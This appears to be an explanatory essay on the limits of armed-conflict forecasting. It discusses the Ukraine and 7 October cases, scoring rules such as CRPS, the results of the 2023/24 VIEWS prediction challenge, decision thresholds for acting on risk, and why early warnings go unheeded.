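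Human analysts had a mixed record. American and British intelligence warned of a large invasion months ahead, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. The French and German governments were much more sceptical, and Ukraine's president complained in January that the warnings were causing panic. French analysts could see the same troops on the border, but they thought Russia's losses in conquering Ukraine would be far too great.

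The sceptics had a reasonable precedent, because in the spring of 2021 Russia had also massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then withdrawn many of them without invading. A model that counted troops or alarming articles would probably have given a warning both times and been right once. This fits Gartzke's expectation that forecasters can identify crises better than they can tell which ones will become wars. The successful forecast also fits the exception he allowed, because American officials relied on secret information about Russian plans as well as public evidence.

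However, the case doesn't fit the bargaining model itself very well. Washington published much of what it knew and shared more with Kyiv, but Russia still invaded. Putin seems to have badly overestimated his chances of a quick victory, and Gartzke assumes that rational leaders don't make this sort of error on average. American officials correctly predicted the invasion, but many of them also overestimated Russia's chances and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

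Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 shows that even secret information may not be enough to predict such an event. Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers judged it beyond the group's abilities. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that went to press five days before the attack, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, described the Middle East as quieter than it had been for decades. The magazine later changed the passage online, but not in print. A model based on conflict history would have predicted deaths in Israel and the Palestinian territories in October 2023, as in almost any month, but not the deadliest day in Israel's history.

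News models can sometimes detect a danger of armed conflict when a government prepares for it in public, as the news forecast for Venezuela did in 2025. Hamas, however, prepared in secret and wanted its opponents to believe that it had no interest in a war, and the more successful this kind of deception is, the more peaceful the news will look.

### Would another spark have done the same?

Forecasters can answer much of this by pointing out that they could still measure how ready Tunisia was for a revolt, even if they might not be able to predict Bouazizi's protest. Similarly, a fire service measures how dry a forest is and warns people when almost any spark would start a fire, without predicting which match will do it. According to this argument, if Bouazizi had stayed at home that day, some other incident would have set off the protests within months.

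A simple calculation shows what such a forecast could offer. Suppose potential sparks occur at random, about 12 times a year. If each has a 1% chance of starting an uprising, the chance of an uprising within a year is

1 − e^(−12 × 0.01) = 11%

If each has a 10% chance, the figure is 70%. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds of country apart would be very useful. But even in the more dangerous country, the chance of an uprising in any one month would be under 10%, so most monthly warnings would be false however good the data were.

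Events in Tunisia and its neighbours give this reply some support. In March 2010 another street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, set himself on fire in the Tunisian city of Monastir, and no national uprising followed. In January 2011, people in Algeria, Mauritania and Egypt copied Bouazizi. Egypt had a revolution within weeks, while the governments of Algeria and Mauritania survived, so the act alone was clearly not enough. But Trimech's case weakens the view that any such act would have set off an uprising in Tunisia, since the country can hardly have changed much in the nine months between his act and Bouazizi's. Either Tunisia became ready for an uprising during 2010, or the details of the second incident mattered, such as who filmed the protests that followed and how the police behaved.

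To test the claim properly, researchers would have to publish a measure of how ready each country is for an uprising before one occurs. They would then list every potential trigger, including those that led to nothing, and compare how often triggers led to uprisings in countries with high and low scores. If 10 out of 100 did so in high-scoring countries and 4 out of 400 in the others, the measure would be working. The list would be difficult to compile from news, because a self-immolation that starts a revolution gets thousands of articles, while one that changes nothing may get a few lines in a local paper. If the list left out too many of the triggers that led to nothing, it would overstate the risk of an uprising in every country.

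Researchers also have to measure a country's readiness for revolution independently of whether one happened. Kuran explains that after a revolution, people exaggerate how early they turned against the old government, because early opposition is now to their advantage. Historians who rely on these accounts will conclude that the country had been angry for years, even if the revolution almost didn't happen.

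Jones and Olken's comparison of successful and failed assassination attempts comes close to testing whether another event would soon have set off the same change. If an autocrat's death only brought forward a change that was coming anyway, the countries where the assassin failed should have caught up after a few years. Instead, NBER reports that differences were still visible a decade or more later. This is evidence against the idea that another event would soon have had the same effect, at least for changes that depend on removing a leader. It doesn't settle the question for mass protests, where one incident may more easily replace another.

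The same measured readiness might also imply different risks in different countries. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small group of revolutionaries who use violence to convince the public that many people oppose the government. The model allows two stable outcomes. In one, a revolution may happen, and social and economic conditions affect how many people are likely to join. In the other, it is certain that no revolution will happen. If real countries work like this, two with the same scores on every structural indicator could have very different risks, depending on what people in each expect their fellow citizens to do.

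### When one person decides

The comparison with a forest fire works best where thousands of people could provide the spark, and less well when one person makes the decision. Friedrich Engels thought that it made no difference who that person was, and wrote of Napoleon that if he had not existed, "another would have been found". Kuran rejects this because nobody knows enough about how great leaders emerge to be sure that one will appear when a revolution needs one, and because a gifted leader might join the government instead and save it.

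Kuran accepts that many generations of talented revolutionaries may achieve nothing if few people want change. On this view, social conditions limit what a leader can do, so a forecaster who measures those conditions can rule out many outcomes. Forecasters can narrow down possible invasions in a similar way. In 2021 only a handful of countries had an army capable of invading Ukraine, and only Russia was moving troops to the border.

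Past that point, more data on conditions in the two countries would hardly have helped. A different Russian president with the same army and grievances might have kept the troops where they were, and there are too few similar presidents to calculate how often they go to war. Forecasters can look at how often past build-ups led to war, but there are few cases, and a different person made the decision in each. Forecasters most need information about what the leader intends and believes, and before February 2022 the governments that had some of it got it through espionage.

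## How much can forecasts improve, and what should they report?

How much conflict forecasts can improve depends on how much of their error comes from missing information rather than chance. In early 2022, French and American analysts saw the same Russian troops near Ukraine, but the Americans also had secret information about Russian plans and were much surer of an invasion. Some of the French uncertainty was therefore what statisticians call *epistemic*, meaning that better data or models could reduce it. They call the rest *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, such as whether an assassin's bullet hits.

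### Is it chance or missing data?

For yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score splits into these two parts. If a forecaster gives a probability *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

A better forecast can shrink (*p* − *q*)² to zero, but *q*(1 − *q*) remains. Suppose a model puts the risk of war at *p* = 5% in a group of countries where the true risk is *q* = 10%. The expected score is 0.0025 + 0.09, so correcting the model would remove less than 3% of the error, and the rest looks like chance.

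If researchers found a way to measure how loyal each country's army is, and learned that the risk is 18% in half of these countries and 2% in the other half, a forecaster's expected score would improve from 0.09 to 0.0836. Part of the error that looked like chance would turn out to come from missing data, and another measurement might reduce the error again. Nobody can work out how low the score could go, because nobody can rerun the same year a hundred times and count the wars.

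Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, suggest that some violence may seem random only because researchers lack data on what the main actors want. Their models estimate total uncertainty, without separating the part due to chance from the part due to missing data.

### The doubts of 2017

Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, warned against expecting too much from big data and machine learning. They accepted that machine learning can capture complicated combinations of causes, but the data on those causes vary widely in quality, and patterns from past wars may not hold as the world changes. They doubted that forecasts for whole countries would be much use in practice and saw more promise in local ones. The later study of Colombia and Indonesia only partly supports that hope, since very detailed local data showed where violence would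 persist but not when it would break out.

Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asked whether forecasts fail because models and data are poor, in which case forecasts should gradually improve, or because some aspects of conflict will always be unpredictable. He left the question open and proposed research that could help answer it. His own study of bond markets suggests that governments may act to avoid the wars everybody expects, which would permanently limit how accurate forecasts can be.

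Other researchers were more hopeful. In *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017) welcomed the debate and argued that peace researchers must make forecasts to be useful to policymakers. Some also object to judging the field by famous surprises, because most conflicts are less surprising. Forecasts that researchers in Oslo made in 2011 partly support this. Hegre and colleagues found them reasonably accurate, and better for major conflicts than for minor ones, although they missed some region-wide changes.

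These replies show that forecasts are already useful, but not that they will get much better. A good way to look for a limit on improvement is to give many teams the same task and see whether any of them does much better than a simple rule.

### Thirteen teams and one task

The VIEWS project did this in its 2023/24 prediction challenge, with money from the German foreign ministry. In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams had forecast changes in the number of deaths, and most of their models did worse on common measures than always predicting no change. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, Vesco nevertheless argued that the complex models were probably detecting a real signal. But the models were hard to interpret, and Vesco called for tools to make their results easier to understand.

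*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the new task, for which thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions. Each contribution predicted monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, either for each country in the world or for each grid cell in Africa and the Middle East. The main test covered July 2024 to June 2025, and teams could use data only up to April 2024. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October.

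The organisers asked teams for a probability distribution instead of a single number. A team could submit up to 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month. If 700 of 1,000 were zero, the forecast gave a 70% chance that nobody would die. A single number is least informative for peaceful places with a small risk of disaster, because the most likely death count is zero until the disaster comes. The average can also mislead, because a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but only the first should worry an aid agency.

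The teams tried very different methods. Randahl and Vegelius estimated how likely a country was to move from one state of conflict to another. The PaCE team searched for past episodes in which deaths had followed a similar curve. Others used transformers. The conflictforecast.org team entered a random forest that combined conflict history with 15 news topics.

The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks. One always predicted zero deaths, and another repeated the latest month's death count for every future month. A third, called Conflictology, treated the death counts of the last 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. If a country had nine months without deaths and three months with 40, 60 and 200 deaths, Conflictology gave every future month a 75% chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other counts. The organisers added Conflictology late, on their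 scoring committee's advice, so they did not use it to judge the entries. Two contestants, Drauz and Becker, had already built their model on the same idea.

### How to score a distribution

The main score was the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It measures how far the possible outcomes in a forecast are from what happened, with an allowance for how spread out they are:

CRPS = (average distance between a possible outcome and the real one) − ½ × (average distance between two possible outcomes)

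A lower score is better. If a forecast is a single number, the second part is zero and the score is the size of the error, measured in deaths.

Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. Forecast B gives equal chances of no deaths and 120 deaths. If nobody dies, A's possible outcomes are wrong by an average of 0.1 × 101, or 10.1 deaths. Two outcomes drawn at random from A differ 18% of the time, always by 101 deaths, so the average distance between them is 18.18. A's score is its average error minus half that distance, or 10.1 − 9.09 = 1.01.

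| | If nobody dies | If 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| Forecast B | 30 | 30 |

If people die in one month out of ten, A averages 9.09 and B averages 30. If they die in half of the months, A averages 41.41 and B does better. A confident forecast therefore scores better only when the confidence is justified.

In country-level forecasts for 2018 to 2023, always predicting zero deaths had an average CRPS of 56.8, and Conflictology had 49.4. Assuming that the latest month's deaths would continue was much worse, at 158.2. Most of that error came from 2023, because this benchmark projected the enormous death toll of October 2022 over the whole year.

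### Who won?

PRIO published an interim ranking in February 2025, about halfway through the main test. Conflictology, a simple rule that requires only a list of the previous year's deaths, was ahead of every team's model for both countries and grid cells. For countries, Randahl and Vegelius's model and a statistical model by Patrick Brandt were close behind.

For grid cells, the next best entries were the *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* models. Mittermaier and colleagues report that these models finished the year first among all contributions. The ranking doesn't show whether they also overtook Conflictology, because Conflictology was a benchmark rather than a contribution. Hegre and colleagues left the full evaluation to a second article.

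The news-based entry was not among the leaders that PRIO named in February. Even a high rank would not have shown that news helped, because the entry also used conflict history. To measure how much news contributed, its team would have to run the same model without the news topics and compare the scores. The task also suited forecasts based on conflict history, because most deaths occur in wars already under way, where news adds least to the record of past violence.

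### What the forests gained

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* combines two kinds of model. One estimates the chance that anyone will die in a cell in a given month, and the other estimates how many people would die if anyone did. Each forecast is a set of 1,000 numbers. If the chance of any deaths is 30%, the program draws 300 of them from the second model's distribution and sets the other 700 to zero. Mittermaier and colleagues trained separate models for each month of the forecast year, using inputs that included conflict history, geography, climate, population and some economic data.

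The table compares the average CRPS of the main version with two benchmarks. The benchmark in the third column is like Conflictology but also uses deaths in neighbouring cells.

| Year | Always zero | Last 12 months, with neighbours | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.130 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 1.127 |
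| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 0.215 |

The forests did better than every benchmark in all six years, but their lead over the best one ranged from about 10% in 2018 to less than half a per cent in 2021 and 2022. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data to test whether such small differences matter. In a simulated 2018, replacing a tenth of the good forecasts of violence with forecasts of zero worsened the score by 0.018. The real model's average lead of 0.007 was therefore worth a few percentage points of accuracy. This shows that the lead is useful but not that it is more than luck, for which the wins in all six years are better evidence.

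The forests' gains came from places with violence. When Mittermaier and colleagues ranked the forests and five benchmarks by CRPS separately in each country, the forests came only fifth overall. The forests never predicted a risk of exactly zero, so they scored slightly worse than the benchmarks in every country where nobody died. In countries with at least one death that year, they had the best average rank.

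Like other systems, the forests were better at predicting where people would die than when. They also put the chance of any deaths below 1% in a cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where a significant number of people died.

Forecasts may have more room to improve than the small gains suggest. Most of the teams worked from similar data, so they may all have lacked the same information. Improvements are also hard to see in the score, because a handful of wars determine most of it. Chadefaux and Schincariol would probably still say that forecasts are close to their limit, since they found that adding other data to recent deaths improved forecasts very little.

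### A few wars outweigh all the others

The sizes of wars have a *heavy tail*, which means that the largest are so much bigger than the typical one that they dominate any total or average. Suppose 32 wars each kill at least 1,000 people, and half of the wars that reach any given size go on to reach four times that size. Sixteen wars stop soon after 1,000 deaths, eight soon after 4,000, four after 16,000, two after 64,000 and one after 256,000. The last one passes a million deaths and kills about twice as many people as the other 31 put together. A researcher whose sample missed that war would badly underestimate the average.

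Real data are similarly uneven. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that conflict killed people in 77 countries from August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine, which came next. A forecast that was 10% off for Ukraine would have been wrong by about 5,700 deaths. Completely missing a new civil war with 1,000 deaths would have added only 1,000 to the error. A model could therefore beat its rivals by tracking the war in Ukraine slightly better, even if it missed several new wars elsewhere.

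The grid-cell scores contain an even more extreme case. The errors that Mittermaier and colleagues report for 2023 imply that UCDP's data placed at least 115,000 deaths in a single cell in October 2022. These deaths almost certainly belong to the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and the number is probably an estimate for a longer campaign that UCDP had to enter under one place and date. That one entry, out of 157,320, accounts for almost two-thirds of all deaths in the 2022 test, and therefore the same share of the error of a forecast of zero. The forests' predictions for the other cells could not change the average error much.

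The challenge therefore had other scores as well. One sorts death counts into 11 ranges, from zero to more than 1,000, and depends only on how much probability the forecast gave to the right range:

score = −log₂(share of the forecast's possible outcomes in the right range)

A small adjustment keeps the score from becoming infinite when the share is zero. A forecast of certain peace scores about 10 whether one person dies or 100,000 do. On this measure, Conflictology's score for countries was 59% lower than that of always predicting zero, but on CRPS it was only 13% lower. Forecasters should publish both scores, because an agency that feeds refugees needs to know the scale of a war, while a mediator may care more about whether one starts.

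### When is a risk high enough to act on?

Even when the forecast risk of war is only 15%, and peace is therefore more likely, acting now can be better than waiting. As in Mueller and Rauh's costing of false alarms, acting is worthwhile on average when the risk is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

Suppose an aid agency can store food near a border for $2 million. If war breaks out, having the food there saves $20 million in emergency flights and other costs. Storing the food is worthwhile when the risk of war is above 2/20, or 10%, so the agency should act on a 15% risk. If it does so 20 times, it will spend $40 million. It can expect three wars, in which the food saves a total of $60 million, and 17 cases in which nobody needs it. The programme would save $20 million more than it spent, but an auditor who counted only the 17 cases would call it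 a failure.

The practical reason to publish a distribution is that different actions are worth taking at different levels of risk. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 possible outcomes in a forecast include deaths, and 20 of those exceed 1,000 deaths. The 15% risk of any violence is enough to justify storing the food. An evacuation plan might cost $100,000 and save $10 million, but only in a large war. The plan is worth paying for if the risk of a large war is above 1%, and the forecast puts it at 2%, so the agency should pay for the plan too. A forecast that gave only the most likely number of deaths, zero, would justify neither action.

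The rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events with a forecast risk of 15% happen about 15% of the time. If they happened only 5% of the time, the agency would act on 20 warnings for every war, spending $40 million to save $20 million. Forecasters should therefore publish how often violence followed each level of forecast risk. They should do this separately for countries that have long been at peace, because good calibration in countries at war could hide poor calibration elsewhere.

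Forecasts also have to arrive in time. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) looks only six months ahead because it judges that a year is probably too long to predict how violence will develop, though it does not test this. The forests still beat their benchmarks over 14 months, but mainly by identifying dangerous places. Long-range forecasts may therefore be good enough for deciding where to build a warehouse, even if they can't show when to stock it. PRIO similarly presents the VIEWS forecasts for 2026 as a way to decide which places should get attention and resources first.

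### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

If a warning leads someone to prevent a war, the warning will look wrong. Suppose a model issues 100 warnings, each correctly giving a 20% risk of war. If no one responded, about 20 wars would follow. If governments respond to every warning and prevent half of the wars, about 10 will follow, and the model's forecasts will look twice as high as they should have been.

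This can also distort later forecasts. A model that learns from the new data will put the risk at 10% in similar cases. Governments that respond only when the forecast risk reaches 15% will stop responding, and the risk will return to 20%. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls such forecasts self-negating and notes that machine learning developed without taking this problem into account. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. For example, a public warning might scare investors away and weaken a government already in trouble.

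Forecasters could use this effect to excuse any false alarm by describing it as a war that somebody prevented. The effect probably explains few false alarms at present, because governments seldom respond to warnings on the scale needed to prevent a war. To check this, researchers would need a record of what governments and agencies did after each warning. They could not simply compare warnings that led to action with those that didn't, because governments are likely to act on the most serious ones.

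A fixed threshold would make a fairer comparison possible. If an agency acted only when the risk was at least 10%, and always did so, places with a risk of 10.5% would be much like places with a risk of 9.5%, except that they got help. Much less violence later in the places that got help would suggest that the help worked. But conflict is so rare that collecting enough cases could take many years.

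### Why warnings go unheeded

Governments use the forecasts, but it is hard to find out what for. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to the fund that pays for part of the system, the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning but rarely tell the VIEWS team how, because the subject is politically sensitive. More than 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS data over 5,500 times from a UN data platform in 2025. These figures show interest, but PRIO acknowledges that it cannot tell which decisions the forecasts influenced.

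Researchers, officials and aid workers discussed the gap between warning and action at the Data for Peace conference in Stockholm in June 2026. The Center on International Cooperation published the conference report, *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, that September. The report describes the gap as more than a technical problem and raises the questions of how much trust, accountability and political will people need before they act on a warning, and whom early warning systems serve and belong to. The last question matters for VIEWS-PIN, which PRIO's own assessment gave only two points out of five for involving local and national actors, the people who would have to live with a decision based on the forecasts.

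The centre's *Warning Without Response* also blames limited political will, but it finds faults in the systems too. Many systems warn only when a crisis is imminent, which leaves little to do except try to calm it. They also tend to detect protest and violence better than underlying causes, such as rising inequality between groups or declining trust in the state.

*Africa's atrocity prevention gap*, an opinion article in Graphic Online, argues that early warning systems repeatedly identified rising risks in South Sudan and the Central African Republic, and it blames the lack of a timely response mostly on political divisions and weak institutions. That is plausible for these two countries, which have had so much violence that even a crude baseline would flag them. Better forecasts would hardly have changed the decision. The argument is weaker for countries that have long been at peace, where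 most warnings are false and officials have good reason to hesitate.

Politicians also have little to gain from prevention. A minister who pays for mediation has to defend the cost now and, if it works, cannot prove that it prevented a war. When the risk of war is 15%, doing nothing is safer for the minister's career, even if acting would cost the country less.

One way around this is to agree on the response before the warning comes. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the VIEWS team on a system that would feed conflict forecasts directly into its decisions about food crises. They are also exploring insurance that pays out automatically when a conflict index passes a fixed level, so that money could arrive before a crisis without a new political decision. Donors would have to accept in advance that some payments will go to places where no crisis follows.
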